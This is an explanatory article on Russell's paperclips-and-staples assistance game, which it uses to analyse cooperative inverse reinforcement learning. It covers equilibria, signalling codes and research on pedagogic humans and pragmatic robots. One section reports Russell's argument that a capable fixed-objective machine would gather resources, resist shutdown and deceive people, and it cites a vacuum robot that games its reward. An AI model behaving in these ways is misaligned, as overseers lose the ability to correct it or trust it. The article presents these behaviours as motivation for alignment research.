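# The paperclips-and-staples game: Stuart Russell's toy example of a robot learning what a human wants

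## What is the paperclips-and-staples game, and where does it come from?

The paperclips-and-staples game is a toy problem in artificial intelligence in which a robot has to help a person without knowing what she wants. The robot's only evidence is one small thing she does first. The technical paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game as a worked example. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper, later retold it for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he named the human Harriet and the robot Robbie.

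Harriet needs office supplies. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees what she has made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, which ends the game.

How well it went depends on Harriet's tastes. Write θ (theta) for the value of one paperclip to her in dollars, somewhere between 0 and 1. A staple is then worth 1 − θ. If the two players make p paperclips and s staples between them, the payoff is

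θp + (1 − θ)s.

In Russell's example, if Harriet values paperclips at 45¢ and staples at 55¢, then 10 paperclips and 20 staples are worth 10 × 45¢ + 20 × 55¢ = $15.50 to her. The two values always add up to $1 by convention. Only their ratio matters, because doubling both would double every payoff without changing anyone's choice.

Robbie receives the same payoff as Harriet and has no other goal. Only Harriet knows θ, and Robbie starts by treating every value from $0 to $1 as equally likely.

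| Move | Value to Harriet | Value if θ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet makes 2 paperclips | 2θ | $0.90 |
| Harriet makes 1 of each | 1 | $1.00 |
| Harriet makes 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | $1.10 |
| Robbie makes 90 paperclips | 90θ | $40.50 |
| Robbie makes 50 of each | 50 | $50.00 |
| Robbie makes 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | $49.50 |

By design, Robbie can make 100 items if he mixes paperclips and staples but only 90 if he makes just one kind. The mixed batch is a safe choice because it is worth $50 whatever Harriet's tastes are. With no evidence about her tastes, Robbie would choose it, because 90 of either item would be worth only $45 on average. But if Harriet values paperclips at 12¢, 90 staples are worth $79.20 to her, so the safe choice costs her $29.20.

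### Why the game looks circular

The Harriet who values paperclips at 45¢ would make two staples if she were working alone, since $1.10 is the most she can get. But Robbie is watching, and his batch is far bigger than hers. If two staples prompt him to make 90 more, she ends up with 92 staples, worth $50.60. If one of each prompts him to make 50 of each, she ends up with 51 of each, worth $51.00. Making one of each is therefore better for her, because she loses 10¢ on her own move but gains 50¢ on his.

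This works only if Robbie interprets her move correctly, which depends on how she chooses. If she ignores Robbie when choosing, she has reason to make one of each only if she values a paperclip at exactly 50¢, where all three of her moves tie, and two staples could mean any value below that. If she takes his response into account, one of each can mean a range of values around 50¢, and two staples then indicate a stronger preference for staples. Her best move therefore depends on how he will interpret it, which in turn depends on how she chooses. Russell notes that this kind of circularity is typical of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and that the mathematician John Nash proposed the idea of an equilibrium to deal with it.

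We need four terms to explain how an equilibrium breaks the circle, and two of them describe Robbie's beliefs. His *prior* is the set of probabilities he gives to the possible values of θ before Harriet moves. Here the prior is uniform, so θ has a 10 percent chance of lying between 0 and 10¢ and the same chance of lying between 40¢ and 50¢. His *posterior* is the set of probabilities he gives to those values after he sees her move.

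To infer θ from Harriet's choice, Robbie needs some assumption about how she picks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which she makes two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If Robbie sees two staples, he can rule out every value of one third or more. The remaining values, between 0 and one third, are still equally likely, so the mean of his posterior is one sixth, or about 17¢.

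Robbie needs only that average to decide what to make. The payoff changes in a straight line with θ, so the expected value of any batch is its value at the average θ. At an average of one sixth, 90 staples are worth $75, 50 of each are worth $50, and 90 paperclips are worth $15, so Robbie makes 90 staples.

A *strategy* is a complete plan. Harriet's strategy gives a move for every value of θ she might have, and Robbie's gives a reply to each of her three moves. A *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. If Harriet switches moves when θ is one third and again when it is two thirds, Robbie's best response is to answer two staples with 90 staples, two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and one of each with 50 of each.

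An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Harriet's switching points of one third and two thirds are not part of an equilibrium. When paperclips are worth 40¢ and staples 60¢, her plan has her make one of each, which leads to a total of $51. Given the replies Robbie has settled on, making two staples would lead to 92 staples, worth $55.20, so she would change her plan. The equilibrium switching points are about 44.6¢ and 55.4¢.

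A game can have more than one equilibrium. MIT's lecture slides *A Quick Introduction to Game Theory* (2026) include a game in which two players each choose left or right, and each scores a point only if they choose differently. Both left–right and right–left are equilibria, so the players need some way to coordinate on one of them.

### What the example is for

The game is part of Russell's larger argument about how people build AI. In what he calls the standard model, engineers build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective and start it. This did little harm while machines were weak, because anyone who had given a machine the wrong objective could usually switch it off, fix the problem and try again. Such mistakes are easy to make, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a vacuum-cleaning robot from an earlier edition of Russell's textbook. If its designers reward it each time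 it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

Russell argues that the approach becomes untenable with more capable machines. Such a machine will pursue its objective however wrong the objective is. It will gather whatever resources help and resist attempts to switch it off, because both serve that objective. It may even deceive people into thinking that they gave it a reasonable objective. On his account, this behavior requires no malice or consciousness because it is part of a good plan for reaching the goal.

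His alternative rests on three principles, which he offers as a guide to researchers and not as laws for a machine to obey:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. He asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing a whole life she might lead, and to say which she would choose. The machine values its own survival only as a means of being useful. Its uncertainty about the objective is supposed to make it listen when people shout at it to stop, because it can learn from them. A machine that was sure of the objective would have no reason to listen. The machine can also observe people's choices, which give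 evidence of what they want.

An earlier version of the principles, in Russell's (2017) talk slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, referred to "human values" where the book refers to preferences. He explains in the book that "values" led people to think he wanted to install a moral code, when he meant only whatever a person finds desirable, even something as minor as pizza.

The game gives each principle a simple form. Robbie's payoff is the same as Harriet's. His uncertainty about her preferences is a uniform prior over a single number. The only human behaviour he observes is Harriet making two items, each a paperclip or a staple.

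Russell had already helped start a method for learning what someone wants from what she does. Early in 1997 he was talking with two colleagues who studied how fruit flies and cockroaches move. They hoped to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward, but they didn't know what reward the insects were maximizing. Walking down a sloping, uneven road to the supermarket, Russell noticed how the ground changed his gait, and realised that they had the reverse problem, which was to work out the reward from the behaviour. He called this inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL.

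IRL can work very well. Russell's favourite example is the work on model helicopters by Pieter Abbeel, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper. Copying an expert pilot's control movements fails because conditions are never quite the same twice. Abbeel's program instead inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, then flew it better than the pilot, who reacted more slowly and kept making small errors.

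Russell has two complaints about IRL as a way of building helpful machines. The first is that, in the usual form of IRL, the robot adopts the goal it infers. That works for a helicopter, but a robot that watches Russell every morning should learn that he wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot record the preference as the human's and treat satisfying it as its job.

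His other, more basic complaint is that IRL treats the human as someone doing a task as if nobody were watching. Russell imagines a robot in medical school that learns surgery by observing an expert. A surgeon who knows she has a student will not operate as she would alone. She may explain what she is doing, point out mistakes to avoid, such as cutting too deep or stitching too tightly, and describe what to do if something goes wrong. None of this helps her complete the operation, so an algorithm that expects ordinary surgery cannot interpret it.

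The paperclips-and-staples game isolates this second complaint. Harriet cannot explain or point, so she can teach Robbie only through what she makes. To teach him, she has to make something different from what she would make alone. Because the game has three possible moves and payoffs in cents, we can work out exactly when making something different is worth the cost.

### From H and R to Harriet and Robbie

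The numbers have stayed the same since the first version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the players **H** and **R**, for human and robot, and give them the same three moves each, the same payoff formula and the same uniform prior. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his three co-authors, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, were his advisers. They present the game as an example of apprenticeship learning, in which a person first demonstrates a task and the robot then works on its own. They use it to prove that in some games a human does better by not demonstrating as an expert would, and one worked example is enough to prove that. The calculation is in the paper's supplementary material.

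The payoffs in the 2016 version are plain numbers. Dollar amounts appear later, on a "paperclips vs staples" slide in Russell (2019), *Provably Beneficial AI*, a talk with the same title as the one from 2017. The players on the slide are still H and R. With θ at 0.49, two staples are worth $1.02, one of each is worth $1.00, and two paperclips are worth 98¢. The slide marks one of each as the best opening because it leads to a total of $51.00, compared with $46.92 for two staples.

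Chapter 8 of *Human Compatible* names the two players and calls the example "the paperclip game". The 2016 paper describes the game's solution as the optimal equilibrium, which allows for other equilibria, but Russell writes in the book that there is only one.

The general name also changed, from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in the paper to assistance game in the book. Russell uses the newer name for any situation in which a human has preferences and a robot tries to satisfy them without knowing what they are. The newer name is now applied to the earlier paper as well. Filan (2021) opened an interview with Hadfield-Menell by introducing the CIRL paper as part of his work on assistance games, and Russell lists the paper under that heading in *The Future of AI*, a lecture for a Berkeley course.

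The example also appears in the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell writes with Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. Earlier editions defined the goal of AI as building systems that pursue an objective their designers supply. In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig (2021) drop the assumption that the system knows the objective and say that it may have to learn what to maximize while it is operating.

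## How is the game solved, and is there only one solution?

The easiest way to solve the game is to start with Robbie, who moves last. Suppose that after seeing Harriet's move, he expects a paperclip to be worth m dollars to her and a staple 1 − m dollars. He then expects 90 paperclips to be worth 90m dollars, 90 staples to be worth 90(1 − m) dollars, and 50 of each to be worth $50. He makes 90 paperclips only if 90m is more than 50, which means m is above 5/9 of a dollar, or 55.6¢. He makes 90 staples only if 1 − m is above 5/9 of a dollar, which means m is below 44.4¢. Between those two values, he makes 50 of each.

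Now suppose Harriet expects him to answer two paperclips with 90 paperclips, two staples with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. Her moves lead to these totals:

- two paperclips: 92θ
- one of each: 51
- two staples: 92(1 − θ)

Making two paperclips leads to more than $51 if θ is above 51/92, or 55.4¢, and making two staples does if θ is below 41/92, or 44.6¢. Between those values, she does best by making one of each.

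We still have to check that Robbie would want to reply as Harriet expects. If he sees two staples, θ lies between 0 and 41/92, so its average is about 22¢ and he should make 90 staples. If he sees one of each, the average is 50¢ and he should make the mixed batch. If he sees two paperclips, the average is about 78¢ and he should make 90 paperclips. Neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

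A Harriet who values paperclips at 45¢ is only just inside the middle range, where she gives up 10¢ on her own move to gain 50¢ on the robot's. The gain shrinks quickly as θ falls, because each cent off the value of a paperclip adds 90¢ to the value of 90 staples. At the cut-off of θ = 41/92, the cost and the gain are both 10.9¢. At 44¢, she would give up 12¢ on her own move to get a batch worth 40¢ less than 90 staples.

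Russell says in a note that he chose the numbers "just to make the game interesting", and the size of the mixed batch matters a lot. If Robbie could make only 45 of each, Harriet's choice to make one of each would lead to a total of $46. Even a Harriet who values the two items equally could get $46 from 92 of one kind, so she would never have a reason to make one of each.

### What the solution is worth

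We can also average the players' payoff over all possible values of θ and compare it with what they would get if Harriet were *literal*. A literal Harriet picks what is best for the task itself and ignores what the robot will infer, so she makes two of whichever item she prefers.

| How they play | Average total |
|---|---|
| Robbie ignores Harriet's move and makes 50 of each | $51.50 |
| Harriet chooses literally and Robbie interprets her that way | $69.00 |
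| The published equilibrium | $69.27 |
| Robbie is told θ and Harriet chooses for herself | $69.28 |

The item Harriet prefers is worth 75¢ on average. If Robbie ignores her, she gets $50 from him and $1.50 from her own two items, for a total of $51.50. If she chooses literally and he pays attention, she gets 92 of her preferred item, worth $69 on average. In the published equilibrium, she makes one of each about 11 percent of the time, for a total of $51. The rest of the time, the total averages $71.50.

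Watching Harriet is therefore worth $17.50, and her teaching adds only another 27¢. Teaching changes the outcome only when she is close to indifferent. It then gains her $2.50 on average, and almost $5 when θ is very near 50¢. Once she teaches, telling Robbie θ outright would add less than a cent.

Russell's remark that Robbie never learns Harriet's preferences exactly, but acts just as he would if he knew them, is very nearly right. Suppose a paperclip is worth 55.5¢. Harriet makes two paperclips, and Robbie responds by making 90 more. The 92 paperclips are worth $51.06, while the total would have been $51 if she had made one of each. But Robbie's 90 paperclips are worth $49.95, and if he had known her preferences, he would have made 50 of each, worth $50.

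The mismatch arises because Harriet's cut-off, 51/92 of a dollar, counts her own two items, while Robbie's, which would be 50/90, does not. So the remark fails when a paperclip is worth between 55.43¢ and 55.56¢ or, by symmetry, between 44.44¢ and 44.57¢. These ranges cover about one case in 400, and the mistake never costs more than 11¢.

### Six codes

Russell found this equilibrium by *iterated best response*. You start with a strategy for Harriet, find Robbie's best response to it, find Harriet's best response to that, and repeat until nothing changes. Russell claims that this is the only equilibrium, but that does not follow from finding it this way.

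Russell starts by assuming that Harriet acts literally, making one of each only if she values paperclips and staples exactly equally. When Robbie sees two paperclips, he estimates that a paperclip is worth 75¢ on average and makes 90 more, which he expects to be worth $67.50. When he sees one of each, he infers that θ is 50¢ and makes 50 of each. Harriet's best response is then to make two staples if θ is below 44.6¢, two paperclips if it is above 55.4¢, and one of each in between. Robbie's best replies to this strategy are the same as before, so the procedure stops.

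When the procedure stops, it has found an equilibrium, but there may be others. Russell's instructions allow any starting strategy, and a different one can lead to a different equilibrium. Suppose Harriet starts by making two staples when she prefers paperclips and two paperclips when she prefers staples. Robbie's best response is to answer two staples with 90 paperclips and two paperclips with 90 staples. Two staples now lead to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90θ, or 2 + 88θ, and two paperclips lead to 90 − 88θ. Comparing these with the $51 from making one of each gives Harriet cut-offs of 39/88 and 49/88, or 44.3¢ and 55.7¢. Robbie's average estimates of a paperclip's value are still about 22¢, 50¢ and 78¢, so he has no reason to change his replies, and the procedure stops.

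Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, even though this reversed arrangement looks perverse. If Harriet values paperclips at 12¢ each, she makes two of them, worth 24¢, and Robbie responds with 90 staples, for a total of $79.44. If she made two staples instead, he would make 90 paperclips and the total would drop to $12.56.

Russell calls the link between Harriet's moves and her preferences a code, or "a language, if you like". There are six ways to pair her three moves with Robbie's three replies. Each way gives a different code, and all six are equilibria.

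| Reply to 2 paperclips | Reply to 1 of each | Reply to 2 staples | Harriet's cut-offs | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples | 44.6¢, 55.4¢ | $69.27 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 50 of each | 44.3¢, 55.3¢ | $69.03 |
| 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 44.7¢, 55.7¢ | $69.03 |
| 50 of each | 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 44.6¢, 55.8¢ | $68.53 |
| 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 44.2¢, 55.4¢ | $68.53 |
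| 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 44.3¢, 55.7¢ | $68.28 |

The cut-offs are almost the same from one code to the next because Harriet's two items matter so little compared with Robbie's batch. In every code, her moves divide the values of θ into a low group averaging about 22¢, a middle group averaging about 50¢ and a high group averaging about 78¢. Robbie's best reply to each group is the same whichever move Harriet uses to signal it.

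So Russell is wrong that the game has only one equilibrium, though his solution is the best of the six. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who say they computed equilibria for the example exhaustively, call his solution optimal without claiming it is the only equilibrium.

### Equilibria that leave a move unused

Some equilibria are not in the table. Suppose Harriet chooses literally, making two of whichever item she values more, or two of either if she values them equally. Suppose also that Robbie would respond to one of each by making 90 paperclips. Harriet then has no reason to make one of each. If a paperclip is worth 49¢ to her, one of each leads to a total of $45.10, while two staples lead to $46.92. At 51¢, the totals are $46.90 for one of each and $46.92 for two paperclips. Robbie loses nothing by planning a poor reply to a move Harriet never makes, so literal choice is also an equilibrium.

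Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that literal choice is not part of an equilibrium. In their version, the literal human makes one paperclip and one staple at exactly 50¢, and the claim is true provided the robot has to reply sensibly even to a move that has zero probability.

Game theorists have ways of ruling out equilibria that depend on foolish replies to unexpected moves. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the well-known *intuitive criterion* in 1987. Under this test, an observer who sees an unexpected move should rule out every type of player who would have lost by making it, whatever reasonable reply the observer gave. If any remaining type would then be certain to gain from the move, the equilibrium fails.

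A Harriet who values paperclips at 60¢ gets $55.20 from her literal choice. Making one of each would bring her at most $55.00, if Robbie replied with 90 paperclips, so she would never do it. The same is true of every Harriet outside the range from 41/92 to 51/92. Those inside the range could gain, but only if Robbie replied with 50 of each. So if he ever sees one of each, he should conclude that θ is in that range. His average estimate must then be between 44.6¢ and 55.4¢, so his best reply is 50 of each. But given that reply, a Harriet who values paperclips at close to 50¢ would abandon her literal choice, so the equilibrium fails.

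The criterion rules out none of the six codes. Harriet uses all three moves in each code, so Robbie never sees an unexpected move.

Robbie cannot ignore Harriet in equilibrium. If he made the same batch whatever she did, her choice would not affect his, so she would make two of the item she preferred. Her move would then put his average estimate at 25¢ or 75¢, and he would do better by acting on that estimate.

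### Meaning and convention

The philosopher David Lewis studied a simpler version of this problem in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples is Paul Revere, who needed to know whether British troops were coming by land or by sea. A church sexton was to hang one lantern in the tower if they came by land and two if they came by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, since the two men wanted the same thing and only needed to use the same code. On Lewis's account, the lanterns got their meaning from a convention, which each man had reason to follow as long as the other did.

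Harriet and Robbie also want the same thing, and two staples can mean "make paperclips" if they both treat it that way. But unlike the lanterns, staples have value apart from the message. In the reversed code, Harriet has to make items she likes less in order to get more of the ones she likes, so the codes are not equally good, though the best is only 99¢ better than the worst on average.

Economists often start from a different model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In their game of *cheap talk*, an informed person sends a free message to someone who then acts, but the two want somewhat different things. The sender has a reason to exaggerate, so her messages can be credible only if they are vague. In equilibrium, they reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth, and the ranges can be narrower when the two people's interests are closer.

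As in cheap talk, Harriet's choice tells Robbie only the range her preference falls in. This is because she has only three choices, and she has no reason to mislead him. Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything informative. The paperclip game has no such equilibrium, because Harriet values the items she makes herself, so her choice reveals her tastes even if she expects Robbie to ignore it.

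### Why the natural code is the one to expect

In the published code, which we can call the natural one, Robbie makes more of whatever Harriet made. If each player had to pick a code at random, their codes might not match, and they could do very badly. If Harriet used the natural code and Robbie the reversed one, the average total would be $24.80, less than half what they would get if he ignored her.

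One reason to expect the natural code is that it has a higher payoff than any other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, gives a shortcut for checking this. We pair each plan the assistant might have with the human's best response to it, so we don't have to compare every pair of strategies. Robbie has three possible replies to each of three moves, which makes 27 plans to check.

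The best pair of strategies is always an equilibrium in a game like this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that if one player changes strategy alone, the result is another pair judged by the same shared payoff, and no pair has a higher payoff than the best one. But an equilibrium isn't always the best pair, as the reversed code shows. For this reason, a short technical note, *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, describes convergence to an equilibrium as "not very strong". It leaves open how to ensure that the equilibrium is efficient, which in a game with one shared payoff means that no other outcome has a higher payoff.

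The other reason is that the natural code is the easiest to find. Two people who have never met can still coordinate if one option stands out to both, as noon does when they have to pick a meeting time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the literal human provides such an option in assistance games. Both players can work out what someone would do if nobody were watching and start from there.

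In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, while the other shape needs both at the side. A literal human who wants an L might place either block next, but one who wants the other shape has to place a block at the side. A block on top is therefore a sure sign of an L. A human who knows this will put hers on top if she wants an L, so a block at the side comes to mean the other shape.

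Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of best responses reaches a best equilibrium whenever it gives every goal its own move and signalling costs nothing. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because three moves cannot identify every value of θ and signalling can cost Harriet up to 11¢. Russell's calculation shows that one round is still enough.

The calculation's one weakness is that Robbie's reply to one of each depends on what a literal Harriet does when θ is exactly 50¢, an event with zero probability. But if she occasionally makes a mistake, and does so more often when she loses less by it, she is most likely to make one of each when θ is near 50¢. Robbie then has a good reason to answer with 50 of each.

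All this assumes that both players reason from the same starting point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that finding the best pair of strategies is not the same as solving the game, because a real robot must also handle uncertainty about the human's strategy. The best pair is what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. In the conference version, the researchers say that it is "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both players with an agreed strategy. They leave for future research how two independent players reach strategies that are best responses to each other.

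Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this question for players who start without a common language but play many rounds. The human knows what she wants in each round, while the assistant sees only her action and the payoff. She runs a program that plans both players' actions, and she plays her half of the plan. The assistant learns by trial and error which reply to each action gives the highest payoff. She must change her plan only rarely, and the assistant must adapt quickly when she does.

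Over enough rounds, the pair can provably get at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The players learn faster if they agree beforehand on a codebook that links sequences of the human's actions to plans for the assistant, because the human can then spell out a new plan instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. In the paperclips-and-staples game, Robbie can't learn the code this way because he sees only one move and makes one batch, so he needs to know it before Harriet starts.

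## What does the game show about learning preferences from behaviour?

The paperclip game is a very small cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as one in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes, although both players know the prior distribution over θ. In each round, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions, receive the reward and see what the other did.

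| Ingredient | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|
| States | Harriet's stock of paperclips and staples, and the round number |
| Human's actions | 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
| Robot's actions | 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| Transition rule | New items join the stock; only Harriet's action counts in the first round and only Robbie's in the second |
| Possible values of θ | 0 to 1 |
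| Reward | θp + (1 − θ)s for the items made in that round |
| Starting probabilities | No stock, and a uniform prior for θ |
| Discount factor | 1, so Robbie's batch counts in full |

The paperclips-and-staples game is an apprenticeship game, so it has a learning phase and a deployment phase. Each phase lasts one move here, but in other apprenticeship games the learning phase can be much longer, and the robot can act during it too.

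### Three theorems

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must track what the other believes, including what the other believes about her own beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see but does not know θ. In each round she tells Robbie what to do and gives Harriet a rule that lists a move for every possible θ. Harriet makes the move listed for her own value, and the coordinator updates her beliefs about θ. Every pair of strategies in the original game matches some plan for the coordinator with the same payoff. Robbie can work out the coordinator's beliefs himself, so he can play his part in a best pair of strategies using only the current state and his posterior for θ.

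The reduced problem can still be enormous. Even if θ could take only whole-cent values, the coordinator would have 3¹⁰¹ (about 10⁴⁸) rules to choose from for Harriet's one move. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes a way to avoid searching them all. Harriet knows θ and everything Robbie knows, so for each of Robbie's plans we can find her best move for each value of θ separately. Checking Robbie's 27 plans is therefore enough to solve the paperclip game. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this method reduced the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses much larger assistance games.

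In the paperclip game, Robbie needs only the mean of his posterior to decide what to make. Another theorem shows that the same holds for a deployment phase of any length, as long as the reward is linear in θ, because he learns nothing more once he is working alone. The mean may be a value that nobody could have. If Robbie thought that Harriet cared only about paperclips or only about staples, with equal probability, he should make 50 of each, although she would not choose that batch in either case.

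The paperclip game proves the last theorem. If Harriet is literal, Robbie's best response is to run IRL and act on the mean of the values of θ that fit her move. But in some games the human's best response to a robot that does this is to stop being literal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that experienced users will give demonstrations that teach the robot quickly, rather than those that earn the most reward. Designers who assume that users' demonstrations maximize reward will therefore be wrong.

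### How much teaching can be worth

The paperclip game is a poor guide to the size of this effect, since teaching gains Harriet only 27¢ on average. The researchers also simulated a robot that moves around a grid. For the first half of this second game, the human steers the robot from the middle of the grid. The robot then starts from a random square and chooses its own moves. The reward on each square depends on its distance from 3 or 10 known points, and θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1.

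The robot used the same standard form of inverse reinforcement learning with both the simulated expert and the simulated teacher. The expert went straight to the most rewarding square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was but little else. The teacher gave up some reward to follow a path that better matched what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her preferences. In the paper's illustration, this path took her to both areas with high rewards.

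The researchers tested both kinds of demonstration on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. They measured regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. With 3 points, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 points, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3. The robot used the same algorithm in both cases, so the whole improvement came from the change in demonstrations. But no real people took part, and the simulated teacher was built to suit the robot's way of learning.

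A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If the robot expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ can have the same best path, and the teacher can't show the robot which of them is right.

The paperclip game does not show this effect. Suppose Robbie expects Harriet to choose literally but make mistakes, as in the usual model, where the odds of a choice grow exponentially with its value. His best replies are the same as before unless he thinks her choices are almost random. He stops acting on her move only if he expects a Harriet who places no value on paperclips to make two staples less than about 45 percent of the time. Pure chance would give 33 percent.

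### Does IRL understand the code?

Russell writes that a single-agent IRL algorithm "wouldn't understand this code". We can test this by letting Harriet play her equilibrium strategy while Robbie runs IRL.

When Harriet makes one of each, Robbie concludes that a paperclip is worth exactly 50¢ to her. He is far too confident, because it could be worth anything from 44.6¢ to 55.4¢. When she makes two staples, he estimates that a paperclip is worth 25¢ on average, but the right average is about 22¢. Russell is correct about what the algorithm infers, but in this game Robbie's mistakes don't lower the average total, which is still $69.27, because he makes the right batch every time.

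The IRL robot's certainty could lose Harriet money if Robbie had another job to do. Suppose that Harriet makes one of each and then places a second order, for which Robbie can make 100 paperclips, 100 staples or 50 of each. If paperclips and staples are each worth 50¢, the average value, all three options are worth $50. The IRL robot is certain of the 50¢, so it has no reason to ask which option she would like. A robot that understands the code knows that she probably has a slight preference, and that finding out would be worth $2.72 on average.

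The problem is worse when a signal has no value apart from its message. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell points out that under IRL a person cannot describe her goals in words and can only show the system how she would like it to talk.

### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

A *pedagogic* human considers what the robot will learn from her choice as well as what the choice achieves directly. A *pragmatic* robot takes this into account when it interprets her choice. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. In Russell's example, Harriet asks Robbie to fetch a cup of coffee. Robbie can infer that she wants coffee and that she thinks there is some nearby at a reasonable price, because otherwise she probably wouldn't have asked. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away, he should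 tell her instead of setting off.

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues built both ideas into a method for solving CIRL games. They borrowed their model of the human from psychological research on how people teach by example. The human in this model chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and considers how each action will change the robot's beliefs.

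The test case is a kitchen in which the human wants soup but the robot at first believes she wants salad. When she does nothing for a turn, a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach to signal that she wanted salad, so she must want soup. A literal robot doesn't make this inference. The human acts the same way in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot helps her finish the soup.

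In simulations with four recipes, where the human made occasional mistakes, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a literal pair. The rates were 100 and 71 percent when the human made no mistakes, and 29 and 24 percent when she was very erratic.

All 27¢ of the benefit in the paperclip game comes from Harriet, because a pragmatic Robbie makes the same replies as a literal one. The soup example differs in that the benefit comes entirely from the robot's interpretation.

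### What if people are not teaching?

A pragmatic robot can go wrong if it assumes a human is teaching when they aren't. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it is safer to assume that people are teaching or that they are not. Dragan had co-written both the 2016 paper and the kitchen study, so the challenge came from inside the research programme.

They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, the four possible pairs have the following order, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

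1. Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. Pedagogic human, literal robot
3. Literal human, literal robot
4. Literal human, pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot's strategy is a best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help her. Second, the pedagogic human by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. Third, the literal robot's strategy is a best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot cannot help her. The proof holds even if the human is not rational, as long as her attempts to teach do no harm when the robot is literal.

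So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The literal robot's worst case is also better. But the ranking doesn't determine which robot to build, because the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one whenever people teach as it expects.

In the paperclip game, the four payoffs take only two values. The average total is $69.27 if Harriet is pedagogic and $69.00 if she is literal, however Robbie interprets her. Robbie doesn't reduce the total by wrongly assuming that she is teaching, so the game cannot show the risk that concerns Milli and Dragan.

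Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved around a grid of tiles in three colours towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible sets of rules. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points too. Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic robot and checked how often each identified the right rules.

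The pragmatic robot did worst with people who were not trying to teach, as the theory predicts. With people who were trying to teach, it should in theory have done at least as well as the literal robot, but it did slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group behaved like a teacher. The pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot should still have done better than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

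Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small numerical example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from goals but worse at inferring goals from behaviour. However, the robot in the example treats two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. If we correct this prior, the better predictor is also better at inferring goals.

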